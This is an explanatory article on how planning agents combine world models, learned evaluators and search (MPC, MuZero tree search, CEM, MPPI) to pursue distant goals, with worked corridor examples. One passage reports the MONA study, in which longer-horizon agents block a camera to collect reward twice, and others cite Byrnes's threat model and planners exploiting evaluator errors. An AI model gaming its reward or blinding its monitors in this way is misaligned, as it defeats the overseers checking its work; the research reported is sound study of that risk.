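# Goal-directedness from planning with a world model and a learned evaluator

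## What are the parts of an agent that plans with a learned evaluator?

An artificial agent that plans with a world model and a learned evaluator simulates several possible futures, scores each one, and acts on the plan with the best score. *Agentic Robotics* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how robots select and revise their own behaviour, uses the example of a robot that must put a cup inside a cabinet. Suppose the cabinet is shut. In one simulated future, the robot carries the cup straight to the shelf and knocks it against the door. In another, it tries the handle while still holding the cup, and the cup falls. In a third, it opens the door first and then fetches the cup, which ends up on the shelf. The third future scores highest, so the robot reaches for the door. If the cup later slips from the gripper, the robot repeats the procedure from the new situation.

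The *world model* predicts what will follow from a sequence of actions. At its core, according to *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it takes a current state and an action and predicts the next state. Feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point produces a *rollout*, which is one simulated future. The *planning horizon* is the number of steps the agent simulates ahead. The world model does not rank the outcomes it predicts, so it predicts a broken cup and a shelved cup by the same calculation, without marking either as better.

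Ranking requires an *evaluator*, the part that gives a predicted future, state or plan a score. A programmer can write one by hand, such as a function that counts the pieces left on a chessboard. A *learned* evaluator is instead trained to assign scores. The *planner* generates candidate action sequences, runs them through the world model, uses the evaluator to score the results, and selects among them. The agent usually executes only the first part of the selected plan and then searches again from the new situation, which is called *replanning*. Every candidate requires a rollout, as the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out, so a robot that must act several times a second can compare only a limited number of futures.

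The last part is the *policy*, a mapping from situations to actions. The word has a wide and a narrow sense. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto use the wide sense in *Introduction* (2018), the first chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a numerical signal). In this sense, a policy may be a lookup table or involve a long search, so the whole planning agent has one. In the narrow sense, a policy is a trained network that outputs an action directly, without looking ahead. Planning agents often use such a network to propose the candidates. A *model-free agent* learns to act without a separate, built-in world model. Sutton and Barto's chess master shows how the parts work together in a person, by anticipating replies and counterreplies and also judging at a glance how desirable a position is.

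### Reward and the evaluator's score

*Reward* is the training signal that the agent receives at each step, and it is easy to confuse with the evaluator's score. In the standard notation, set out in Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an agent in state *S*ₜ at step *t* takes an action *A*ₜ. One step later it receives a reward *R*ₜ₊₁, a single number, and is in a new state *S*ₜ₊₁. For chess, the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. Sutton and Barto advise against also rewarding captures, because the agent might then find a way to capture pieces while losing the game.

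What training tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

*G*ₜ = *R*ₜ₊₁ + γ*R*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*R*ₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a delay of ten steps shrinks a reward to about 35 percent of its size. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

The agent receives reward only for things that have happened, so the planner has to compare simulated futures using the evaluator's scores alone. Reward shaped those scores during training. It may stop once training ends, but the agent continues to select actions using the scores. If a future's score differs from the reward it would bring, the agent acts on the score.

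Learned evaluators differ in what they predict. A *reward model* predicts the reward, or a person's preference, for a single step or a short segment of behaviour. Engineers need one when no formula can compute the reward, such as when it depends on whether a person will be pleased. For language models, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), engineers usually train the reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so that it gives the answer people preferred a higher score. Hu and colleagues list a similar model for robotics, RoboReward, which learns from graded videos, including videos of failed and half-finished attempts.

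A *value function* predicts the return, the total discounted reward the agent will collect from a given state onward. The prediction assumes some way of behaving from then on, so the same state can have a higher value under a skilled policy than under a clumsy one.

A playground slide illustrates the difference between reward and value. The example comes from a discussion beneath *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Suppose the reward is for being high up. Someone who has just started down the slide still gets a high reward, but the value of their position is low because they will soon be at the bottom. As an invented numerical example, let the reward at each step equal the height in metres, and let γ = 0.9. At the top of a three-metre slide, the reward is 3, but the later rewards are 2, 1 and then 0 for good, so the value is 2.9. A platform two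 metres up gives a reward of only 2, but it gives the same reward at every later step, so its value is 20. An agent that ranked places by value would therefore stay on the platform, even though ranking them by reward would lead it to climb the slide.

Sutton and Barto compute a less extreme case. In a small grid world, any move out of square A earns 10 points and any move out of square B earns 5. The agent moves at random and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. With γ = 0.9, square A has a value of 8.8, less than its reward of 10, because the agent lands near the edge, where it is likely to lose points. Square B leads somewhere safer, so its value is 5.3, slightly more than its reward of 5.

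Training can produce a value function in two main ways. One averages the returns observed after each state. The other uses the fact that a state's value equals the expected next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. After each step, it moves the old state's estimate slightly towards the reward just received plus γ times the current estimate for the new state. Because each estimate is updated using another estimate, information about a late reward spreads backwards to the states that lead to it.

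The distinction between a reward model and a value function is not always clear. When the only reward arrives at the end and γ is 1, the return is the same from every earlier point. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses this to show that a language-model reward model trained to score unfinished answers consistently has, in effect, the same training objective as a value function. Confusing the two can do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers people who compare two stretches of behaviour partly by where each one leads, while the fitting procedure assumes that they count only the rewards within each stretch. It proves that, under certain conditions, the fitted "reward" is then the value, up to a constant. An agent trained on that reward treats a state that was good only as a step towards something else as good in itself.

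Another kind of evaluator learns the distance to a target that the user supplies, such as a picture of the cup on the shelf. This target is an *explicit goal*, which the user states and can replace without retraining the system. The simplest way to score a plan is to measure how far its predicted result is from the target in the world model's internal coordinates. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, show why this can mislead. In one of their tests, two rooms are joined by a doorway, so a spot just behind the wall is close in a straight line but many steps away. They therefore trained an evaluator on recorded movements to estimate how many steps remain to the target.

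With one world model and a standard search method held fixed, switching to the learned distance raised success from 84 to 100 percent in the 25-step version of the task and from 13 to 73 percent in the 100-step version. With a second world model, success at 100 steps did not improve (52 percent before, 49 after), so the better evaluator was not always enough. Sommer and Schilling also prove that straight-line distance can rank two targets differently in two world models that both predict perfectly, so even perfect prediction does not determine which futures the agent will prefer.

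### Current systems with these parts

The parts are defined by what they do, and one network can serve as several of them. In *Cosmos Policy* (2026), researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford University retrained a video-generating model to serve as policy, world model and value function. From camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, it outputs a short sequence of arm movements, a prediction of what the cameras will show afterwards, and the value of that predicted state. To plan, the system generates several candidate movements, predicts the result of each, and executes the one with the highest value. Each attempt receives a reward between 0 and 1 only at the end. The researchers labelled every earlier moment with that final reward, discounted by the number of steps remaining.

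Planning was not effective when the world model and value function were trained only on human demonstrations, because these mostly showed successes and included few examples of failure. The researchers then let the robot make its own attempts, recorded how each one ended, and trained on those as well. After that, planning completed two difficult real-world tasks at a rate 12.5 percent higher on average than acting on the policy's first proposal.

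Sommer and Schilling's system, RP1, has a separate world model, evaluator and planner, and the planner is also learned. It needs 9 rollouts per decision, while the strongest conventional search method used 9,000.

Agents built on language models follow the same pattern in text. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls it "propose–simulate–score". In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), one model proposes actions on a web page, a world model simulates the outcome of each, and a judge model attaches a confidence score and a reason. If every candidate scores low, the reasons go back to the first model, which proposes new actions. It is less clear that the simulation is what improves the choice of action in such systems. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) cites two studies that replaced a world model's training targets with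 mismatched or empty ones and found that much of the benefit remained. In such cases, the scorer may be able to identify the better action with little help from the rollout.

### Goal-directedness and the puzzle it poses

*Goal-directedness* is the tendency to bring about some outcome across varied circumstances, switching methods when the usual one fails. Drawing on work about natural systems, *What does it mean to be an agent?* describes goal-directed processes as reaching and maintaining a stable end state by making changes that offset disturbances. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* names persistence and adaptation as the two classical criteria, but it counts revising the goal itself as part of adaptation, which the definition above does not require.

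A robot planner in *Back on Track* (2026) fits the definition closely. A policy normally controls the robot. When the planner intervenes, it searches for movements that take the robot by a different route back to states from which the policy can finish the same task. It scores each rollout by summing the values along it.

Goal-directedness comes in degrees. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees through cold nights and open windows, but it can do nothing if somebody unplugs the heater. A robot that regrasps a dropped cup can handle more kinds of trouble if it also looks for another way in when the cabinet door sticks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari. At level 0 a system only reacts. At level 1 it can restate a goal but is easy to divert, and at level 2 it keeps the goal within a single context or over a short time.

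Some researchers dispute that such scales measure a property of the system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a system's inner workings. This objection partly applies to the definition given here, because an observer has to choose which outcome to look for and which disturbances to try. But once the observer has chosen these, whether the cup reaches the shelf is a matter of fact.

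In his post, Byrnes expects future AI systems to combine a world model, a planner and a value function trained by reward. He calls such a system "obviously goal-directed by design", a phrase that others would dispute. But he adds that the goals it pursues depend on the current state of the value function. The designer writes a search procedure and chooses a training signal, and neither contains the goal in the form in which the trained agent pursues it.

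Suppose the cup robot's evaluator learned from videos that people had graded, and every video with a high grade ended with the cup on the shelf and the counter clear. The evaluator could fit those grades by giving high scores to "cup on the shelf" or to "nothing left on the counter". The robot will open doors and recover from slips to achieve whichever goal training produced, and no line of its program states which one that is. Giving the robot a target picture reduces this ambiguity because someone has specified the goal, but a learned distance still determines what counts as getting closer to it.

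## How does choosing one step at a time become pursuit of a distant objective?

A planning agent decides what to do next, does it, and then decides again. A pursuit that lasts for hundreds of steps therefore has to come out of the rule behind each separate decision, and most planners of this kind use some version of the same rule. For a candidate plan of *H* actions, the world model predicts what follows each action, and the planner computes

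score = *r*(1) + γ*r*(2) + γ²*r*(3) + … + γᴴ⁻¹*r*(*H*) + γᴴ*V*(*s*(*H*))

Here *r*(*k*) is the predicted reward on step *k*, *s*(*H*) is the predicted state after the last action, and *V* is the evaluator's score for that state. The agent takes the first action of the highest-scoring plan and then replans. Engineers call this loop *model predictive control*.

The formula follows from the definition of the return, which equals the discounted rewards of the next *H* steps plus γᴴ times the return from the state reached by then. The planner can predict the rewards of those steps by simulation, and a value function estimates the return that follows. Without that estimate, the planner would ignore all rewards after step *H*. Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, call such planning "myopic".

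The simulated part can be very short. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) uses this formula to control robots, with a default horizon of three steps. The tasks include getting a simulated humanoid over hurdles and fitting a wrench around a nut with a real robot arm, where one attempt could last 128 steps.

Some designs leave out part of the formula. PlaNet, an early system from *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), adds up predicted rewards and has no value function. A planner for a simulated moon lander in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) also has no value function. Over 25 simulated steps, it adds up predicted rewards and subtracts a penalty for the predicted probability that the episode ends, using weights its designers chose by hand. The planner in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues,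 2026) scores only the final state, by its distance from a target picture. Anything after the last simulated step can affect a planner's choice only through the final state's score, which the first two planners lack.

### A corridor with two exits

An invented example shows what the last term does. An agent stands at cell 0 of a corridor and can step left or right. Entering cell −1 gives a reward of 1, entering cell 10 gives a reward of 10, and either one ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward on step *k* is multiplied by 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. The left exit is one step away and is worth 1, while the right exit is ten steps away and is worth 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.87.

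The planner simulates three steps. An exact evaluator would score each cell by the best return available from it, which is 5.31 for cell 3 and 4.30 for cell 1. With these scores, the possible plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Where it ends | Score with no evaluator | Score with an exact evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left exit, on step 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, left, left | Left exit, on step 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
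| Two steps right and one left, starting right | Cell 1 | 0 | 3.14 |
| Right, right, right | Cell 3 | 0 | 3.87 |

With no evaluator, the agent goes left and collects a reward of 1. With the exact evaluator, the value of 5.31 at cell 3 discounts to 3.87, so the agent goes right. None of the simulated futures contains the right exit, so it affects the decision only through the values the evaluator assigns to cells 1 and 3.

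Those numbers don't need to be accurate. The agent would go right if cell 3 scored anything above 1.37, because 1.37 × 0.9³ is about 1. The evaluator could therefore underrate that cell by almost three-quarters without changing the decision.

The discount factor also has to be high enough. Below about 0.774, a reward of 10 discounted over nine steps is worth less than 1, so an agent with an exact evaluator goes left. At 0.7, going right is worth 0.40.

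The agent with no evaluator has a further problem if it starts somewhere else. Its three-step plans can reach the left exit from cells 0 to 2 and the right exit from cells 7 to 9. From cells 3 to 6, no plan reaches either exit, so every plan scores zero and the agent has no reason to prefer any move.

If the evaluator were exact everywhere, the agent would hardly need to search. A single simulated step to cell 1 gives 0.9 × 4.30, which is 3.87 again. Looking further ahead helps when the evaluator is wrong about nearby states, or when the environment has changed since the evaluator was trained.

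### Finding a high-scoring plan

There are only eight possible three-step plans in the corridor, so the planner can check them all. The lander has four possible actions at each step, which gives more than a thousand trillion possible 25-step plans. A robot arm can move each joint by any amount, so it has infinitely many possible plans. In both cases, the planner can simulate only a small sample.

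A planner could draw plans at random, score them and keep the best. The number of samples this needs grows exponentially with the number of quantities to control (Honda, 2025, *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*). Practical methods use the scores they have already computed to decide which plans to simulate next.

**Tree search** suits problems with a limited set of distinct moves. MuZero is the classic version with a learned world model. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it on three board games and 57 Atari video games. Its planner grows a tree of possible futures from the current position, one simulation at a time.

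Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree. At every state it takes the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is *Q*, the average score of earlier simulations that took this move. The other is a bonus for moves that a trained policy network considers promising but that the search has rarely tried. If the policy gives a move probability *P*, the search has taken it *N* times, and it has taken all the moves at that state *T* times in total, the bonus is close to

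1.25 × *P* × √*T* / (1 + *N*)

Suppose a position has two moves, each with *P* = 0.5. Move A has an average of 0.6 after eight visits, and move B an average of 0.5 after one. The bonus is 0.21 for A and 0.94 for B, so the next simulation takes B despite its lower average. If the averages stay the same, the search keeps taking B until it has six visits. The bonuses are then 0.26 for A and 0.33 for B, so A has the higher sum and the search returns to it.

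When a simulation steps beyond the edge of the tree, the world model predicts the new state, the value function scores it, and the planner adds it to the tree. The planner then updates the average value of every move on the path, using the discounted rewards predicted from that move on plus the discounted value of the new state. This is the planning formula with the length of the path in place of *H*. When the simulations run out, the agent favours the move that the search visited most often.

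MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 per decision in Atari. Each simulation added one state to the search tree, so an Atari search added about 50. An Atari game could last 108,000 frames, or 27,000 decisions at one every four frames. Almost all of a game that long lay outside any one tree, so the value function had to estimate the rewards beyond the tree.

Search helped more in some games than in others. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches up to about a hundred times longer than those used in training. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attributed to a less accurate world model. MuZero also played Atari well when it chose moves directly from the policy network, without looking ahead.

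**The cross-entropy method (CEM)** samples whole plans and repeatedly adjusts the distribution it samples from. The lander's planner starts with a probability for each action at each of the 25 steps. It draws 384 plans, simulates and scores them, and keeps the best 48. Then it shifts the probabilities towards the actions in those 48 plans and draws again. After four rounds, the lander executes the first action of the best plan. For continuous movements, the planner uses an average and a spread for each step instead of probabilities for each action.

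In the corridor, each of a plan's three steps initially has a 50 percent chance of going right. Of 384 plans, about 48 will be "right, right, right". With the exact evaluator, these are the best 48. If the planner moves the probability of each move seven-tenths of the way towards that move's frequency among these 48 plans, the chance of stepping right rises to 85 percent at every step, and about 61 percent of the next batch will go right at all three steps. Without the evaluator, the best 48 plans all begin with a step left, so the same procedure lowers the chance of stepping right first.

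**Model predictive path integral control (MPPI)** keeps every sampled plan but gives the better ones more influence. In Honda's description, the planner draws plans by adding random variation to the plan from the previous step, simulates and scores each one, and takes a weighted average of their actions. The weights are proportional to

exp(score / temperature)

A very low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring plan, while a very high one weights all plans about equally. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) describes these weights as the ones that maximise the average score minus a penalty for departing from equal weights, where the penalty is proportional to the temperature. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the planner search harder, which can also make it exploit the evaluator's errors more.

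Suppose the corridor agent can move at any speed up to one cell per step, and the planner has drawn only two plans, full speed right with a score of 3.87 and full speed left with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the plan to go right gets 95 percent of the weight, and the weighted average of the two plans moves the agent right at 0.89 of full speed. At a temperature of 10, the weights are 57 and 43 percent, and the agent moves right at only 0.14 of full speed. Honda warns that this averaging can be dangerous when a vehicle can pass an obstacle on either side, because the average of the two plans steers straight into it.

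Many systems combine these methods. Hansen, Wang and Su's TD-MPC draws a batch of plans, keeps the best, and weights them as MPPI does. It uses the weighted plans to adjust the average and spread of the plans it draws next, then repeats the process. It also adds some plans proposed by a trained policy, but discards those that score badly, so they don't affect the result.

CEM and MPPI remain standard in current research. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) released shared implementations of both in *stable-worldmodel* after finding that at least five recent projects had each written their own CEM. Small differences between separate implementations make it hard to tell whether a better result comes from a better method.

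### Why the agent persists

The corridor agent's program contains no commitment to reach cell 10. Suppose something pushes the agent from cell 4 back to cell 1. At the next decision, it compares the right exit, now worth 4.30, with the left exit, worth 0.90, and heads right again. It doesn't need to detect the setback or remember what it was doing, because it chooses every action from its current cell, using the same evaluator.

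Replanning makes the agent goal-directed. An agent that made a ten-step plan once and followed it without revising it would stop at cell 7 after the tenth step.

The corridor also shows how long a detour the agent will accept to reach the right exit. Suppose an obstacle lengthens the route and the evaluator's scores reflect this. From cell 0, the agent accepts up to 12 extra steps, because the right exit is then still worth 1.09, more than the 1 available on the left. With 13 extra steps, the right exit is worth only 0.98, so the agent goes left.

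The limit rises by two steps for every cell the agent advances, because the left exit gets further away as the right exit gets closer. At cell 5, the agent accepts up to 22 extra steps. Past effort plays no part in the calculation, though to an observer the agent would seem to become more determined the more effort it had invested.

Agents do not need to replan after every action. The planner in *LeWorldModel* executes the first few actions of each plan before it searches again. Each simulated step builds on the last prediction, so errors accumulate over a long rollout until the agent starts again from a fresh observation. If an agent executes three actions between observations and something pushes it during the first, it cannot correct for the push until it has finished all three.

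Replanning can also make an agent less persistent. If two routes score almost equally, small random differences between searches could send the agent first one way and then the other. Honda describes a robot approaching an obstacle with equally good paths to the left and right. From far away, a sampling-based planner gives both paths similar weight and doesn't choose between them. As the robot gets closer, chance variation favours one side and the planner settles on it.

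Planners usually start each search from the previous plan, shifted forward by one step, which should help the agent stick to a choice it has made. But the old plan is only a starting guess, and the agent drops it as soon as the search finds a plan that scores sufficiently better.

### What lies beyond the horizon

Now suppose a wall blocks the corridor between cells 5 and 6. The world model includes the wall, so the planner predicts that stepping right from cell 5 will leave the agent where it is. The evaluator has had no further training, so it still gives every cell its old score.

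Cell 5 scores 6.56, the highest of any cell the agent can still reach. A three-step plan scores 4.78 if it ends there, 4.30 if it ends at cell 4, and 3.49 if it ends at cell 2. The agent therefore walks to cell 5 and stays there, apart from an occasional step back and forth when plans tie. It would do better to turn round, because the left exit is six steps away and still worth 0.59, while waiting at the wall earns nothing.

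A somewhat longer search does not solve this. With a horizon of six steps, the planner simulates the walk to the left exit and finds the 0.59. But waiting at cell 5 for six steps scores 3.49, because the outdated score for that cell is much larger than the available reward. The planner would have to look 23 steps ahead before discounting shrank the outdated score enough for the agent to leave.

The outcome changes if the agent can get round the wall in three steps: one sideways, one forward, and one back into the corridor at cell 6. A three-step plan can now end there, and the cell's old score of 7.29 discounts to 5.31. That is more than 4.78, so the agent goes round the wall. Nobody has retrained the evaluator, and it may never have scored a cell on the side path.

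If the detour takes five steps, a three-step plan that starts along it ends on the side path. The agent will choose that plan only if the evaluator scores some cell there higher than cell 5. Search adapts the agent's behaviour within the three-step horizon, but the agent's pursuit of an objective beyond that horizon depends on the evaluator's scores.

Hansen and colleagues describe a similar division of labour in a simulated humanoid. They suggest that planning may help it move its joints accurately, while long-term value estimates can guide broader behaviour, such as the direction it runs.

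Real planners also get stuck at walls. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that had to reach a point on the far side of a wall with a door in it. They warn that scoring states by their distance from the target in the world model's internal coordinates can create many local minima, which are states that, like cell 5, score better than all nearby states but aren't the target.

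Destrade and colleagues trained the internal coordinates so that distance would reflect the number of steps needed to reach the target, and planned with MPPI. Their best version, in which the distance from A to B could differ from the distance from B to A, succeeded in 71 percent of trials with one set of training data and 96 percent with another. The best model trained without these step counts succeeded in 55 and 89 percent. They attribute the remaining failures to inaccurate scores, and expect the scores to be least accurate for distant targets because training covers few widely separated pairs of states.

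Sommer and Schilling's two-room task allows a comparison across search methods. All their planners looked 25 steps ahead, even in the 100-step version of the task. In that version, with one of the two world models, replacing straight-line distance with the learned number of steps raised MPPI's success from 20 to 68 percent. A method that improves a plan by following the slope of its score rose from 24 to 68 percent, and CEM reached 73. With the same evaluator, these three quite different searches had similar success rates. Their rates were also similar with the second world model, at 49 to 53 percent, although CEM had gained nothing from the change there.

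Sommer and Schilling's own learned planner used the same evaluator with the first world model and reached 99 percent. Ordinary planners can succeed with an evaluator that points the right way over a long distance, but a better search method can succeed much more often with the same evaluator.

Boyalakuntla and colleagues offer less direct evidence. They kept the world model and the MPPI procedure but changed how the value function learns, how the planner scores final states, and how the policy that proposes plans learns. The average total reward rose from 199 to 466 on the hurdles task, with large differences between training runs, and fell from 852 to 658 on a running task. Because they made all three changes together, it is unclear how much of either result came from the evaluator.

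### How intermediate scores become subgoals

At cell 0, the corridor agent's best plan ends at cell 3. Cell 3 has no reward, but the agent makes that one decision as if cell 3 were its destination. One step later, its best plan ends at cell 4. Because the evaluator scores the states along the way, the agent can pursue a distant objective as a series of nearby ones that a short search can reach.

In the two-room task, the doorway is the useful nearby objective. When the evaluator counts the remaining steps, the planner heads there first, even though the user supplied only a picture of the final position.

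The same mechanism could work for objectives that are not places. In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes assumes the evaluator scores any concept in the world model, including abstract ones such as differentiating both sides of an equation. He imagines an agent whose evaluator gives a high score to inventing a better microscope. The planner finds that a smaller laser would make this possible. Byrnes argues that the agent will work on the laser as a problem in its own right only if the evaluator starts giving a high score to inventing a smaller laser.

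If one search can reach both inventions, the agent does not need the new score for the laser, because a plan that produces the laser and then the microscope scores well for ending with the microscope. The laser needs its own score when the microscope lies beyond the search horizon. Suppose the microscope scores 10 and takes five more steps once the laser exists. At a discount factor of 0.9, the laser should then score 5.9, and a search that reaches only as far as the laser will select plans that produce it.

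Byrnes concludes that the evaluator must keep learning while the agent works. The value-function training described earlier would raise the laser's score only after the agent had built small lasers and then used them to make better microscopes. An inventor needs the score to rise before anyone has built either, based on a simulated future.

MuZero's training helps connect single-step choices to a distant objective. In Atari games, it moves the evaluator's score for a state towards the rewards received over the next few steps plus the value that the search computed at the end of those steps. The evaluator therefore learns from the planner's lookahead, and later searches can build on what it learned.

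A subgoal's score, like any other, is a single number that does not record what the subgoal is for. Byrnes notes that the human brain, too, seems to have no built-in distinction between things valued as means and things valued as ends. If a colleague supplied the better microscope, the agent's evaluator might still score the smaller laser at 5.9. The agent would then keep trying to build the laser until further learning lowered the score.

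## What makes the pursuit reach far?

The corridor agent reached an exit ten steps away with a planner that looked only three steps ahead. For the same procedure to pursue something hundreds or thousands of steps away, five conditions matter:

1. Training gives weight to rewards that arrive late.
2. The evaluator scores predicted outcomes, and it credits states that come well before the payoff.
3. Its scores stay sensible in situations outside its training.
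4. The world model stays accurate for as long as the planner relies on it.
5. The agent acts on what it simulates.

### Late rewards have to count

A value function can reflect only the rewards that the return includes. In the corridor, a discount factor below about 0.774 turned the agent towards the smaller, nearer reward.

The discount factor γ is often summarized by the *effective planning horizon*, 1/(1 − γ). Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) treat the two as interchangeable in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The horizon equals the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. The weights shrink gradually, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37 percent of its size. The horizon is separate from the number of steps the planner simulates, since a three-step planner can use an evaluator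 trained with γ = 0.999.

At γ = 0, an agent doesn't need a world model. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of rewards without ties, the same policy is then optimal however the world works, which is to take the action with the highest immediate reward. As γ rises, the best policy depends more on where actions lead, so more policies are optimal in at least one possible world. With ten states and two actions, the number grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, provided that γ is close enough to 1 and the agent can't earn the top reward in every state.

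Episode length also limits which rewards count. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) trains a simulated robot's evaluator on recorded episodes and assigns no value to anything after an episode ends, so that the evaluator doesn't treat a crash as though the robot had kept driving. But an evaluator that doesn't receive the time as an input gives a state the same score at step 10 and step 10,000. An agent trained in short episodes could therefore keep pursuing high-scoring states for much longer once nobody stops it.

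*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) shows the effect of the training horizon in a small grid world. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push two boxes into the hole and earn the point twice, but blocking the camera increases its reward only several steps later. The researchers computed policies that accounted for different numbers of future steps, and gave extra reward for steps towards the intended single delivery. Agents with a short horizon delivered one box, while those with a longer horizon blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the extra reward, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

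### Credit has to arrive early

A high discount factor helps little if the evaluator cannot tell a state slightly nearer the goal from one slightly further away. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) reports this failure in a two-room task much like Sommer and Schilling's. The planner used a version of LeWorldModel with its usual score, the distance to the target in the model's internal coordinates. It reached 94 percent of targets 25 steps away, but only 26 percent of those 100 steps away.

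Singh compared these internal distances with true distances. The two rose together over short stretches, but the internal distance levelled off at about 80 units and, beyond about 120, fell slightly. An agent far from the target could therefore improve its score by walking further away. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent finished further from the target than it had started.

Singh then changed only the scoring and kept the same world model. One replacement read the agent's position from the internal coordinates and measured straight-line distance. It raised success at 100 steps from 26 to 88 percent. Another, trained to estimate how many steps separated two recorded camera images, reached 98 percent at both distances. The second was less accurate about straight-line distance, but it scored points on opposite sides of the wall as 24 percent further apart than equally distant points in the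 same room. The two replacements differ by only five trials out of 50, but the jump from 26 percent is much too large to be chance. The study uses only one toy environment.

Some designers deliberately assign the distant payoff to the evaluator. Younger's robot earns a small reward for each bit of progress and a bonus of 1 for reaching its goal. Younger subtracts the bonus from the data before training the part that predicts step-by-step reward, so the planner can account for the bonus only through the value the evaluator gives the last simulated state.

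### Scores have to hold up in new situations

The further an objective is from anything in training, the more of the route to it consists of states the evaluator has never scored. Even for objectives close to the training data, the planner uses the evaluator to score predicted states, which differ from real ones.

Singh encountered this problem with a second set of LeWorldModel weights, whose predictions were less accurate. The learned step counter was wrong by about 10 steps on average for real states and 18 for simulated ones. Retraining it on both kinds reduced the errors to about 7 and 8. Even then, the planner reached 34 percent of distant targets with the step counter, compared with 70 percent with the simpler position score. Singh attributes this to a flexible network making larger errors than a simple linear formula on distorted inputs. That explanation may be incomplete, since retraining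 had removed most of the measured gap between real and simulated states.

Unfamiliar actions cause similar problems. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, replaced the tree search in trained MuZero agents with one that tries every move in turn, whether or not the policy network favours it. Performance fell sharply, even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned world model. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which has five moves, a five-simulation search tries each move once and takes the one with the highest estimated value. This did far worse than following the policy network without search, probably because the value function had learned mostly from moves the policy favoured and made larger errors on the others.

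Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a small Pac-Man game and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned world model helped slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but scores dropped sharply beyond that. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. Even with the simulator, scores levelled off well below what training directly on the new mazes would have achieved, so search made up for only part of what the evaluator and policy had failed to learn.

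### Predictions have to stay accurate

Errors accumulate over a rollout, so even a low error rate limits how far ahead a planner can usefully look. If every simulated step had a 2 percent chance of going irrecoverably wrong, a 5-step rollout would be right about 90 percent of the time and a 50-step rollout about 36 percent. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds that a planner can make the problem worse by selecting plans that look good only because of an error.

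Rollouts can also lose the differences between plans. *HaM-World* (2026) describes world models whose predictions move slightly closer together at every step. Over a long rollout, distinct futures merge, and the evaluator can no longer tell them apart. Predictions can also spread outwards into regions where the evaluator's scores are unreliable.

One response is to look less far ahead. Planners usually do this to save computation, but Jiang and colleagues showed that a shorter effective horizon can also lead to better decisions when the model is learned from limited data. Suppose a robot can take a certain reward of 2, which ends the task, or try a side door. The door has a true chance of 1 in 100 of opening onto a room that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and otherwise gives no reward. But the robot has tried the door twice and got in once, so the chance in its model is one half.

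With γ = 0.99, the door's estimated value under the model is 0.5 × 99, or 49.5, so the robot chooses it. The door's true value is 0.99. With γ = 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.5, so the robot takes the certain 2, which is the better choice even when judged with γ = 0.99. The short horizon helps because it multiplies the error from the lucky observation by a smaller number.

Jiang and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let Γ be the discount factor that defines the task and γ the one used for planning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost by planning with the estimated model is at most

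*R*(Γ − γ) / ((1 − Γ)(1 − γ)) + (2*R* / (1 − γ)²) × √(log(2*SAP*/δ) / 2*n*)

Here *R* is the largest possible reward, *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, *P* is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and *n* is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state.

The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, and it vanishes when γ reaches Γ. The second is the loss from the model's errors. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor 1/(1 − γ)² by 100. Because *n* is under a square root, returning that term to its earlier size takes at least 10,000 times as much data. This is a worst-case limit, so real losses can be much smaller.

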